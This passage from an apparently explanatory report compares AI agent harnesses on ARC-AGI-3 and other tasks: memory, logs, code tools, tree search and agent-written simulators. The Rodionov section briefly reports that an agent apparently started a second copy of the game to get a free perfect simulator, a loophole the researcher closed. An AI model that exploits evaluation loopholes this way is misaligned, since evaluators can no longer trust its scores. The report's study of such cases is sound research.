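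Raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness but 0.6 in the Provider Adapter. Preserving the reasoning state added 81 points at low effort and 36 at maximum. More reasoning and better memory therefore partly substituted for each other, whereas planning and memory reinforced each other in the invented example.

This makes sense if the model spent much of its reasoning in the Standard harness recovering what it had already worked out. Reasoning at length before each action lets a model reconstruct more of the rules from the available grids and notes, but it has less to reconstruct when the rules are still in its context.

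The scoring ceiling makes it hard to tell how strong this effect is. Astra had already reached 98% with the Provider Adapter at low effort, so it could gain at most two more points. The scoring also gives little credit for using fewer actions than the human baseline. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than that baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, yet an agent that matched the baseline on every level would have scored slightly higher.

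The small differences within the Provider Adapter column probably mean very little. One game out of 55 counts for 1.8 points, so the range from 96.7% to 99.9% is less than two games. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run rather than an average, so these scores don't show that high effort works better than maximum.

Unlike scores, costs have no ceiling, and they suggest that reasoning still helped when memory was good. With the Provider Adapter, cost fell steadily as reasoning effort rose, and was 26% lower at maximum effort than with no reasoning. Reasoning more before each action presumably saved enough actions, or enough later text, to offset its own cost. A harder set of games might have shown the same benefit in the scores.

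Two of the results with no reasoning are harder to explain. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning turned off as at low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. With reasoning off, the model may do its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward, while at low effort it thinks privately and loses the result.

Astra also gained 61.5 points from the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off. If that setting really eliminates private reasoning, the harness had almost none to preserve, and most of the gain must have come from something else. Compaction is the obvious candidate, since it would have kept the substance of older moves and notes that the Standard harness drops. The table can't confirm this, because ARC Prize, like OpenAI, changed reasoning preservation and compaction at the same time.

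The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness, and concludes that the harness mattered more than reasoning. That is right for the effort setting, but the setting only changes how much the model reasons in private before it acts. Whatever Astra learned in training about unfamiliar games stays in its weights at every setting, including none.

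### Plans and rules as memory

Astra's notes in the Standard harness give some idea of what it had to remember. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the plans it hadn't finished, in a shorthand it made up for each game. In one game, it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for the colours of moving parts. In another, it noted the turn, its coordinates, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing.

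The coordinates record the state of the world, and an agent that forgot them could often read them off the next grid. But the inferred rules together form Astra's world model of the game, which it had to learn by playing. A harness that discards those rules discards the world model too, and the agent will seem unable to build one. This may explain some of what ARC Prize saw in May.

But the Provider Adapter can only preserve rules the model has already discovered. It would have preserved Opus 4.7's belief in teleportation just as well. Restoring a model's own reasoning therefore shows what the model can do when it keeps its conclusions, but can't show that remembering was the difficult part of reaching them. It also differs from reminding an agent of a commitment, such as the rule about sent invoices, because a user supplies that rule and the agent doesn't need to discover or understand it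 first.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check what the Provider Adapter preserved. ARC Prize describes the reasoning state as opaque, meaning that testers pass it back to the model but can't read it. It might consist mostly of rules, of plans or of a summary of past moves. An experimenter could learn more by giving Sol the readable notes that Astra wrote while playing the same game. If Sol then played as well as Astra, its weakness would be in discovering rules or writing them down. If it still did badly, it would be failing to plan with a world model that was sufficient for Astra.

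### Different models with the same memory

Combining the results for Sol and Astra gives a rough version of the four-way test for a bottleneck. Both models were at maximum effort:

| | Official or Standard harness | Reasoning preserved and history compacted |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, public games** | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| **GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games** | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Better memory added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. Replacing Sol with Astra added about 49 points with poor memory and 60 with good memory. On these figures, the model was a larger limit than memory, because Astra did far better than Sol even with poor memory. Memory still mattered, since better memory settings nearly tripled Sol's score without any change to its weights.

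The rows come from different games, so the comparison between models is inexact. ARC Prize described the public games in its paper as easier for both people and AI than the semi-private ones, but its testing policy now says they are harder. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. But ARC Prize's policy counts a difference of up to 15 points between the two sets as good agreement, and the gap between Sol and Astra with preserved reasoning is four times that limit.

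Astra may also have been better prepared. The benchmark's designers warned that a company could raise its scores by training a model on large numbers of artificial games of the same kind, and the scores can't rule this out. A model trained this way would know more about how such games tend to work, so it would need less memory and exploration in each one.

Comparing only scores from the Standard harness avoids the difference in games. On the semi-private set, Sol scored 7.8%, Opus 5 scored 30.16% and Astra scored 62.7%. All three scores came after the June change to the instructions. News reports often compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but those scores come from different harnesses. The Next Web made this comparison and later corrected it.

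This eightfold increase from Sol to Astra can't be due to a harness with better memory, because the harness was the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, and that Opus 5 also turned the games into algebraic notation. But that notation may have improved its memory as well. The quality of the models' notes probably differed, and when the harness carries forward only what the model writes, a precise one-line description of a rule preserves more than a vague one.

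Opus 5's position is also less certain than the other two. ARC Prize had little time for testing and ran Opus 5 only at high effort, so the model's best score might have been higher. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it did, some of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from better memory. With the two settings, Sol scored 38.3%, higher than Opus 5's 30.16%, although on different games.

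Scores have since risen, and by 20 November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* listed six entries above 96%, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Smaller models scored much lower. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, while its larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%. The list doesn't include the harness each model used. If the two Claude models used the same one, its memory features did little to help Haiku work out the games.

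### The case for a minimal harness

ARC Prize gave models so little help because, as it argues in its paper, a generally intelligent system shouldn't need people to build special support for each new task. An early experiment also showed that such support can make scores misleading. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. A harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another game. Much of the gain seemed to come from human knowledge built into the harness, and it didn't carry over to games where that knowledge didn't apply.

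A single interface also makes it easier to compare models from different companies. The Standard harness gives every model the information it needs to solve each game and lets it decide what to write down, which is itself a useful skill. The harness provides no tools, but when ARC Prize let Astra run code in a different harness, Astra built maze solvers and simulators for individual games.

The argument against special support doesn't apply to retained reasoning and compaction, because these settings contain no knowledge of the games and OpenAI uses them for ordinary work in ChatGPT and its coding agent. The human testers who set the baseline could also remember their reasoning from one action to the next, which a model can't do if the harness erases its private reasoning after each action. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, using the Standard harness as a common test for all models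 and the Provider Adapter to test what a model can do with its developer's own memory features.

ARC Prize warns that neither score represents the complexity of the real world. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and their mechanics and goals are fixed. An agent can therefore establish a rule from one clear observation, and its notes won't become wrong because someone changed the game. In a billing system, other people may edit the code while the agent works, so notes that were correct when the agent wrote them could become outdated.

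The games are also short, designed to last about 20 minutes, and the history overflows mainly because each grid takes up so much text. The agent is given no instruction at the start that it must still follow at the end, so it could score 100% without showing that it can keep a commitment for a week.

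## Which parts of an agent's memory and tools raise its scores

The settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed two things at once, and nobody outside OpenAI could read what they preserved. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory that anyone can read, a text file to which the harness appends every action and its result. The paper varied the tools the agent could use on this file, to compare the value of having a record with the value of being able to compute over it.

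### A complete log and the tools to use it

The agent plays ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games through an ordinary coding harness, Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's. After each action, the harness logs the level, the score, the agent's short plan, the action and the resulting grid. It never summarises or deletes an entry.

Fox and colleagues distinguish accessed information, which is in the context window when the model is called, from accessible information, which the agent can reach only through its tools. Most of these tests allow up to 500 actions per game, and 500 actions produce at least two million characters of grids. The agent's window holds about 250,000 tokens, so the whole log is accessible, but only part of it fits in the window at a time.

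The comparison agent had the same model, tools and window but no log. It saw the current grid on each turn and could save whatever it liked in its own files. These are GPT-5.5's average scores:

| What GPT-5.5 had | Score |
|---|---|
| **No log, all tools** | 24.0% |
| **Log, reading only** | 23.1% |
| **Log, reading and text search** | 27.2% |
| **Log, reading, text search and Python** | 38.3% |
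| **Log, all tools, including file writing** | 41.2% |

An agent that could only read the complete log did no better than one that had every tool and no log. Text search added four points by letting the agent find, for example, every entry where the score changed. Python added eleven points. A program can compare each grid in the log with the next and return one line about what a key does, so the agent can learn from the whole record without loading it into the context window.

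The score with all tools is uncertain by about 3.5 points in either direction, so only the gain from adding Python is clearly larger than the noise. Fox and colleagues didn't test an agent that could only read and had no log, so their results don't show how much a log helps an agent that can't compute. The closest comparison is GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% in ARC Prize's official test, but that test used different games and a different history.

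### What the log added

Without a log, GPT-5.5 relied heavily on its own notes and helper programs. When Fox and colleagues wiped its files at every call, its score fell from 24.0% to 19.9%. With the log, the same wipe lowered its score only from 41.2% to 40.7%. The log's complete record made the agent's own notes almost redundant, at least over 500 actions. The wipe was not total, though, because the agent might still have found its earlier code in its context window or among the tool calls in the log.

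Some of the log's benefit came from having the current grid already in a file, rather than from memory. The agent without a log received each grid in its prompt and had instructions to copy all 4,096 characters into a file before analysing it with code. This agent spent 30% of its tool calls writing files, compared with 5% for the agent with a log, and ran Python less often.

Fox and colleagues also tried a log that kept only the last 25 actions. It gave the agent the same convenient access to the current grid, but the agent scored higher with the complete log, and the difference grew when they took the best of several attempts. So older history must account for some of the gain.

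Each log entry contains the agent's plan as well as a record of the world, and the agent's instructions include a note that it can find its earlier analyses in the file. No version of the log kept the grids but left out the plans, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the records and how much from the unfinished reasoning.

### A game in which the agent built its own planner

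The log made a particularly large difference in m0r0, where the player controls two blocks in a maze. GPT-5.5 wrote functions that predict where the blocks will be after each action, and extended them when later levels introduced a switch. It then ran a breadth-first search, which finds every arrangement of the blocks reachable in one action, then every new arrangement reachable in two, and so on until it reaches the goal.

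Some of the routes it found were more than 50 actions long. With four direction keys, there are about 10³⁰ sequences of 50 moves, far too many to try. But two blocks on a 64-by-64 grid have at most about 17 million pairs of positions, and the search has to check each pair only once for each setting of the switch.

With the log, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs. Without it, the model averaged 34.2%, even though it still had Python and could have written the same search. The search only works if the agent has correctly inferred how the blocks move, and the log provided the evidence for that. One agent wrote a program that replayed every logged action through its own model of the game and checked the predicted grids against the real ones. Opus 4.7's false belief that clicking teleported its character would have failed such a check as soon as the log contained a click that didn't move the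 character.

In m0r0, then, GPT-5.5 needed only a better record to succeed, because it could supply the world model and the search itself. But GPT-5.5 did well with or without the log in cd82, the painting game in which Opus 4.7 scored zero in the official test. Fox and colleagues explain that the current board largely determines how to solve the game. In g50t, GPT-5.5 scored at most 56.3%, despite having a complete record and the tools to search it. The player in that game has to coordinate "ghosts" that repeat the player's earlier paths, and some logs ran to more than 320,000 lines.

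### The same log with different models

Fox and colleagues gave the log to three models, and it raised each model's average score by between 15.7 and 21.0 points. The choice of model could make at least as large a difference. With a limit of 500 actions, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored about the same in an average run, 41.2% and 42.4%. When Fox and colleagues counted only the best run on each game, Anthropic's newer Fable 5 scored 82.1% with two runs per game and GPT-5.5 scored 60.1% with five, even though extra runs can't lower this score.

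Fable 5 averaged 94.6% when it could take 2,000 actions per game. GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with a lower limit, so the difference combines the effects of a stronger model and a higher limit. Two of the three models came out after the benchmark, which may have given them an advantage.

### NetHack over five attempts

NetHack is a much longer game, in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters and a single death ends the attempt. Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 a series of five attempts at the same dungeon and recorded its best score for progress through the game. Over ten series, the mean best score was 24.5% with a complete log of all earlier attempts and 13.5% without one. The agent without the log could still save its own notes between attempts.

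Several series with the log began with one or two scores below 5% and later reached 20% to 40%. One would expect this improvement if the agent were learning from its deaths, though some of what it learned was probably the layout of one particular dungeon.

The instructions also differed, in that only the agent with the log was advised to use Python to track the routes it had explored and to solve spatial puzzles with breadth-first search. Part of the 11-point difference may therefore come from the advice to plan with code.

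Even with the log, GPT-5.6 was still far from winning. An agent can't learn from a record of its earlier moves how to survive a situation it has never met, and a mistake there is fatal. Unlike in m0r0, the agent also can't write a short program that predicts everything the game will do.

### The case that memory and code are enough

The result in m0r0 supports a strong version of the persistence-first view. A capable model might need only a complete record, some files and a way to run code to build whatever planner and world model the task requires. GPT-5.5 did this without being told to write a world model.

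Code also lets agents avoid several weaknesses that appeared in tests without tools, such as poor search in the 8-puzzle and mistakes in a running total. A planner written during a game can fit that game's rules exactly, which would be hard for a general planning module built in advance.

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by Strands Agents on its own product, describes a harness based on Fox and colleagues' log. The harness creates a new agent for every call, and the agent's only information about earlier play comes from the files. With this harness, Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 public games, about 29 per game, and cleared every level.

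Strands Agents compares the 99.95% with Opus 5's official score of 30.16%, but the official test used different games and gave the model no tools. The report includes no run with the same tools but no log, so it's unclear whether the tools or the log produced the gain. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* warns that such scores on the public games are self-reported and that it can't verify them.

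### What weaker models do with the same help

Files and code help only a model that knows what to write. To search m0r0, GPT-5.5 had to infer the rules, choose which facts to include in the state and recognise that a search would help. A computer ran the search, but GPT-5.5 had to design it. The 27-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues tested often failed at this step.

ARC Prize also adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, to play ARC-AGI-3 with memory and code execution. It scored 5.2% on the public games in May 2026. ARC Prize doesn't name the model, so the low score could reflect either the model or the harness, but it does show that memory and code execution aren't enough for a high score. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four versions of a coding agent, all of which could save files and run Python.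 It found that a stronger model or more reasoning often mattered more than the differences between the versions.

Smaller models can still benefit from freedom to improvise, and adding components doesn't always help them. In a competition run by ARC Prize, Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made Qwen 3.6 27B, a model small enough to run locally, play worse.

Experiments with older models tested memory and perception separately. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) had models play familiar video games with either, both or neither of two aids. The perception aid replaced the picture of the board with a text description. The memory aid supplied recent moves and written lessons from them. These are average scores over three runs of 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles:

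| Model | No aid | Memory | Text board | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 57.8 | 102.5 | 66.3 | 108.2 |
| **GPT-4o** | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| **o4-mini** | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 114.2 | 107.1 | 115.3 | 113.3 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |

Memory gave the three weakest models large gains in 2048, but it only brought them from well below random play, which scores 100.4, to about that level. It may only have stopped them from repeating useless moves. It didn't help Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already played better than random. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025), which reports the same kind of test, draws a stronger conclusion, that memory is crucial for games that need long-term planning,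 such as 2048.

OpenAI's o3, one of the two strongest players in the study, wrote the lessons in the memory aid for every model. The aid therefore gave weak models a better player's advice as well as memory.

By contrast, in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, o4-mini scored 1.3 with or without memory, but 5.3 when given the board as text. The three weakest models scored zero in every condition, so neither the text board nor a record of their moves was enough for them to plan a solution.

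*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added reflection and planning modules to models playing 12 video games. The modules helped GPT-4o, but the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B did not follow the same pattern. Across 15 models, longer workflows helped the proprietary ones but did little for the open ones.

Newer tests of this kind can be too small to be conclusive. *AgenticSTS* (2026) compares versions of one agent in the card game Slay the Spire. The agent won 3 of 10 games without a library of stored skills and 6 of 10 with it. If the skills had no effect, a difference that large would still arise by chance more than a third of the time. Reliably detecting a true increase from 30% to 60% would take about 40 games in each condition.

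### When the harness does the bookkeeping

A weak model can gain a great deal from files if the harness organises them and the task needs little planning. *InfiAgent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a list of 80 academic papers to read, summarise and rate for relevance. The harness rebuilt the context before every step from the agent's saved files and its last ten actions. The comparison agent worked from a compressed history with no saved files.

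| Papers covered out of 80, on average | Saved files | Compressed history |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 67.1 | 3.2 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 80.0 | 21.1 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 80.0 | 27.7 |

The small GPT-OSS-20B covered more than twice as many papers with saved files as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with a compressed history. Memory was clearly the bottleneck here, but the task makes this likely, because the list of papers serves as the plan and the agent mainly has to know which ones it has finished. A paper counts as covered if its summary has at least one statement based on its content, so coverage shows that the agent kept going but is weak evidence of how well it understood the papers.

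Claude Code also lets an agent save files, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered an average of only 29.1 of the 80 papers there, and its runs ranged from 11 papers to all 80. The two setups differ in much more than memory, but the result suggests that the agent didn't reliably set up the bookkeeping it needed.

Yu and colleagues warn that saved files don't improve a model's reasoning. If an agent stores a wrong conclusion, later steps may build on it. They consider this a particular risk for small models on very long tasks, though they didn't measure how often it happens. Suppose the billing agent wrongly notes that nothing reads the old tables. After a reset, it will probably trust the note, and better storage would preserve the error without correcting it.

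A raw log offers some protection, because the agent can check a conclusion against what happened. If the billing agent's log contained the output of the nightly export job, the agent could find the mistake by searching for the old tables' names. But it has to think to run that search, and it can't check a conclusion against something it never observed.

### Checking the saved result

Another safeguard is to have a separate reviewer inspect the agent's work. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) does this with agents that operate desktop software. The main agent works through code on files and application data, and uses the screen only when necessary. When it declares a task finished, a second agent receives the original instruction and access to the computer, but not the first agent's plan or account of the work.

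The reviewer was good at finding output that was missing, unsaved or in the wrong place. In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The agent had a complete copy in the downloads folder, but only 8 events had reached the calendar. The reviewer checked the calendar's data and rejected the result.

The reviewer was much worse at recognising wrong answers. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 perfectly completed 29 of the 108 tasks in the test set, OSWorld 2.0. Of the other 79 attempts, 76 reached the reviewer, which approved 68. Yang and colleagues judge that a check for missing or misplaced output could have caught only 14 of those 68. Most of the others contained wrong values or reasoning errors. A reviewer that interprets the same source in the same way as the agent will reach the same wrong answer.

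The reviewer could sometimes catch a wrong value if it worked from better evidence than the agent had used. In a task about 40 sales leads, it worked out each lead's status again and found that the agent had taken one from an outdated record. The agent then found a newer email and corrected the status.

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the harness one at a time. The full harness produced 29 perfect results, compared with 25 without the reviewer, 23 without the memory features (compaction and a saved checklist), and 20 when the main agent operated the screen directly. The first two drops are small enough to be chance. Removing the reviewer lowered average partial credit by 4.1 points, and removing the memory features lowered it by 2.9.

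Yang and colleagues examined the 79 imperfect results and attributed 38 to wrong values or misread instructions and 14 to bad output that the reviewer should have caught. Another 22 involved ambiguous instructions or abilities the model lacked, such as working with audio or video, and 5 were left unexplained. They conclude that reasoning is now the main limit on this agent, but their categories don't include forgetting. If the agent entered a wrong value because compaction had removed an earlier detail, they would probably have counted it as a reasoning error.

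## What agents gain from added search and world models

Fox and colleagues gave agents a better record and left them to plan for themselves. An experimenter can instead keep an agent's memory the same, add a search procedure or a predictive model, and measure how much the score rises. A large rise would suggest that weak planning or a poor picture of the environment had been limiting the agent. The experimenter also has to account for the extra computation, because a search procedure usually calls the agent's underlying model many more times, and extra attempts can raise a score on their own.

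### Tree search in board games

Board games suit this design because the position on the board contains nearly everything a player needs to know. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then uses the network to examine continuations, one simulation at a time:

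1. The program starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree of positions it has already examined. At each position, it takes the move with the highest value of *Q* + *cP*√*N* ÷ (1 + *n*). *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that took the move, and *P* is the network's probability for it. *N* counts the simulations that have taken any move from this position, *n* counts those that took this one, and the constant *c* sets how much the program explores.
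2. When the program reaches a position that isn't in the tree, it adds it.
3. The network estimates who will win from the new position.
4. The program uses this estimate to update *Q* for every move on the path.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.3. After four simulations, A has averaged 0.4 over three tries, and B has scored 0.5 on its only try. If *c* is 1, the formula gives 0.75 for A and 0.80 for B, so the program tries B next. If that simulation returns 0.7, B's average rises to 0.6 and the program picks it again. The search has begun to favour the move to which the network gave the lower probability. After many simulations, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

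AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when it always played the network's most probable move. With a gap of 2,130 points, the weaker player should win about one game in 200,000.

But the network's own skill also came from search. During training, AlphaGo Zero searched before every move, and the network learned to predict which moves the search would choose. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) took this idea much further by training a network to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish, a chess program that searches, on positions from 10 million games. The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess without looking ahead. Stockfish had done the searching in advance, and training had stored much of the benefit in the network's weights.

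The chess network still had trouble finishing games it was winning. It often rated many moves as certain wins, and because it had no record of its earlier moves, it could drift between plans. The 8-puzzle players had a similar problem when they were given only the current board on each call. When the chess network rated all its top moves as certain wins, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among them.

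Tree search needs *f* to predict where each move leads and *V* to evaluate the resulting position. In AlphaGo Zero, the rules of Go supply *f* and a neural network supplies *V*. An agent migrating a billing system starts with neither, so the benefit of search depends on where the agent gets them.

### Puzzles with a built-in check

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games, shows a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The whole puzzle fits in the prompt, so the solver doesn't need to remember anything from earlier. It can test proposed rules on the example pairs and reject any rule that gets a pair wrong.

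*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes harnesses that generate candidate solutions, test them, and use the results to produce better ones. One such harness, from the company Poetiq, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

Better search added 23 points without any change to memory or the model, but it cost 38 times as much, so some of the gain may have come from making more attempts rather than from revising them well. Chollet and colleagues add that the model must already have enough knowledge about the kind of task, and that the harnesses they had seen were specific to one domain.

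Reasoning models also do some of this refinement internally. Gemini 3 Pro solved one puzzle from the older ARC-AGI-1 benchmark with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which searches more, used 138,000 tokens on the same puzzle and did no better.

### Choosing a script and writing one

In machine-learning research, an agent can also check its work by training a model and measuring its accuracy. Researchers usually test such agents on MLE-bench, a collection of competitions from the website Kaggle. AIDE, an influential agent for this work, searches through a growing set of scripts, each a complete attempt at the competition.

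Toledo and colleagues (2025) varied these agents' search policy, which selects the earlier script to work on next, separately from their operators, which write the new script. *DrugSAGE* (2026), a paper on agents for drug discovery, describes the operators in AIRA-dojo, a system from the same line of work. Each operator is a prompted call to a language model to draft, improve, debug or analyse a solution. The improve operator, for example, receives the previous script and its output.

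According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), Toledo and colleagues found that more advanced search policies, including tree search and evolutionary algorithms, brought only marginal gains when the agent kept AIDE's operators, and identified the operators as a key bottleneck. A policy can only choose among the scripts that the operators produce, so if every draft uses the same unsuitable method, exploring them in a better order won't help much. *ScienceFlow* also describes MLE-STAR, an agent that searches the web before starting because agents tend to rely on familiar, outdated models.

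A newer language model doesn't necessarily remove this bottleneck. *MARS* (2026) reports that AIDE earned a medal in 15.6% of attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8% with Gemini 3 Pro, a difference within the margin of error. Its rate of valid submissions fell from 68.9% to 55.6% with the newer model.

But the operators involve memory as well as planning, because someone has to decide which earlier results each one receives. ML-Master, another agent that *ScienceFlow* describes, gives its reasoning engine memory from the script it is improving and from other versions of that script. Improving an operator this way changes both its memory and its proposals, so Toledo and colleagues' result doesn't show whether planning or memory matters more.

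They also found that a script's score during the search could mislead the agent about its score on the final test. Choosing the script with the highest validation score selects partly for luck, and this effect grows as the agent tries more scripts. Suppose an agent writes 100 equally good scripts, and chance makes their validation scores vary with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high. With 1,000 scripts, it will be about 3.2 points too high.

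Longer searches can also bring diminishing returns. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system built to overcome the bottlenecks that Toledo and colleagues identified. On MLE-bench-30, the system reached an average percentile rank of 81.5% after 24 hours, compared with 72.7% for the strongest alternative. Running it for 72 hours raised this only to 83.1%. The design includes several changes, so its lead doesn't show which of them mattered.

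*FML-bench* (2026) compares search strategies more directly by separating each agent's strategy from the software that runs its experiments. Six agents attempted 18 research tasks. A simple agent that always built on its best result so far did nearly as well as the best tree-search agent, and both did much better than the other four.

Two differences may explain why this seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that greedy agents fall into traps. Their greedy agent followed whichever link looked best, whereas a greedy research agent has already run its experiments and knows the results. A research agent can also still improve a mediocre script, while an agent that follows a wrong link may be unable to reach the answer.

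*FML-bench* suggests that greedy search does better when many changes would improve a result, and tree search and evolutionary methods do better when few would. For instance, an agent training an image classifier might gain a little accuracy from each of twenty adjustments, so exploring widely would waste time. If only one unusual method works, an agent that keeps refining its best ordinary attempt may never find it. An agent that explored more widely once its progress stalled outperformed the other six. The paper calls this result initial support for the explanation, and that caution is fair because the researchers designed the agent after seeing the pattern.

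Two other measurements also suggest that more search doesn't by itself raise scores. Agents that spent more computation or produced more varied solutions didn't score significantly higher, while those that settled early on one direction did, although they may have settled early because they had found something good.

### Agents that write a simulator

A research agent can try a script at the cost of some computer time. In ARC-AGI-3, every extra action lowers the score, so it pays to test a plan before playing it. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent that writes its own simulator of each game and tests its plans there. The harness, which runs Codex, supplies empty templates and some general tools but no knowledge of any particular game. The agent works in a loop:

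1. It writes Python functions that predict what each action will do and draw the resulting grid.
2. A verifier replays the recorded actions through these functions and compares the predicted grids with the real ones. The agent has to fix any difference.
3. The agent writes a planner, which looks for a sequence of actions that wins in the simulator.
4. Another program carries out the plan in the simulator and the real game together, and stops as soon as they disagree.

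The harness also repeatedly prompts the agent to replace special cases with more general rules. For example, if the agent has seen a block stop at three walls, the rule "blocks stop at walls" will probably be more useful on the next level than a list of the three positions where it stopped.

This agent finished 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, scoring 58.12%, and 8 with GPT-5.4, scoring 41.29%. Its results varied a great deal. On one game, GPT-5.4 scored 100% while the stronger GPT-5.5 scored 57.80%.

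Rodionov suggests that the agent may commit too early to a wrong simulator, then keep refining it instead of looking for another explanation. The record can't always prevent this, because several sets of rules may fit the same few observations. He proposes keeping several simulators or choosing actions that could prove the current one wrong.

In an early run, one agent appears to have started a second copy of the game, which would have given it a perfect simulator that didn't use up any actions. Rodionov closed this loophole and discarded the results from the vulnerable version.

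The Schema harness takes a similar approach with Anthropic's models. As Fox and colleagues describe it, the agent maintains one function that takes a grid and an action and returns the next grid. A backtest tool checks this function against the record. The agent then uses the function in a breadth-first search for a winning plan.

### A required simulator against a plain log

Fox and colleagues compared their log with both of these harnesses. They rescored the other developers' published runs with a limit of 500 actions per game. Rodionov had allowed 1,500 actions per level, so the agent he scored at 58.12% has a lower score here.

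| | Log, simulator optional | Simulator required | Extra tokens for the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5, average run** | 41.2% | 45.1% | 5.8 times as many |
| **Anthropic models, best of two runs** | 82.1% | 84.4% | 4.2 times as many |

The 3.9-point gap for GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. The log's score is uncertain by about plus or minus 3.5 points, and Rodionov's agent played each game only once. His agent could also see images of the board and had a prompt of about 600 lines, versus about 30 for the log, so the simulator wasn't the only difference. In the second row, Schema chose between runs by Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while the log's score comes from Fable 5 alone.

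The extra tokens might have been more useful for repeated attempts. In the tests by Fox and colleagues, GPT-5.5's best of five runs with the log scored 60.1%, and all five together cost less than one run of Rodionov's agent. But this works only when an agent can start the task over, and the billing agent can't run the real migration five times and keep the best result.

Fox and colleagues report that the agent with the log frequently wrote a world model without being required to, as it did in m0r0, the game with two blocks. The small gaps therefore measure the effect of requiring a world model and don't show that world models are unimportant. They suggest that GPT-5.5 often wrote one when it was useful. To measure the value of having a world model at all, an experimenter would have to stop the log agent from writing one, which is hard to do without also taking away its ability to run code.

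Rodionov tested the effect of the requirement more carefully in a follow-up study. All four agents could save files and run Python, so their memory was much the same. The text agent only had to maintain a written description of the rules, while the simulator agent also had to maintain a simulator and planner in code. A third version added prompts to simplify the code, and the full version added templates and programs for checking the simulator against the record.

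| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Simulator | With simplification | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4, high** | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| **GPT-5.4, extra high** | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| **GPT-5.5, high** | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| **GPT-5.5, extra high** | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Requiring only a simulator lowered the score in three of the four settings. The full version beat the text agent in every setting, by 2 to 13 points, but used roughly two to three times as many tokens, weighted by price. By comparison, combining a stronger model with more reasoning raised the average over the four agents from 34% to 73%.

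Each agent played each game once, so a single bad run could move these averages. In the strongest setting, the full version scored less than 5% on a game where the text agent scored 91%. That failure alone lowered the full version's average by 3.4 points relative to the text agent's. The most reliable result is probably that the full version came first in all four settings.

An unchecked simulator may do harm because the agent spends effort on it and then trusts its mistakes. But Rodionov notes that requiring a simulator to match every cell exactly may lead an agent to model decorative details. MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, avoided this problem by learning to predict the rewards, values and moves that its search needed, without reconstructing the whole board.

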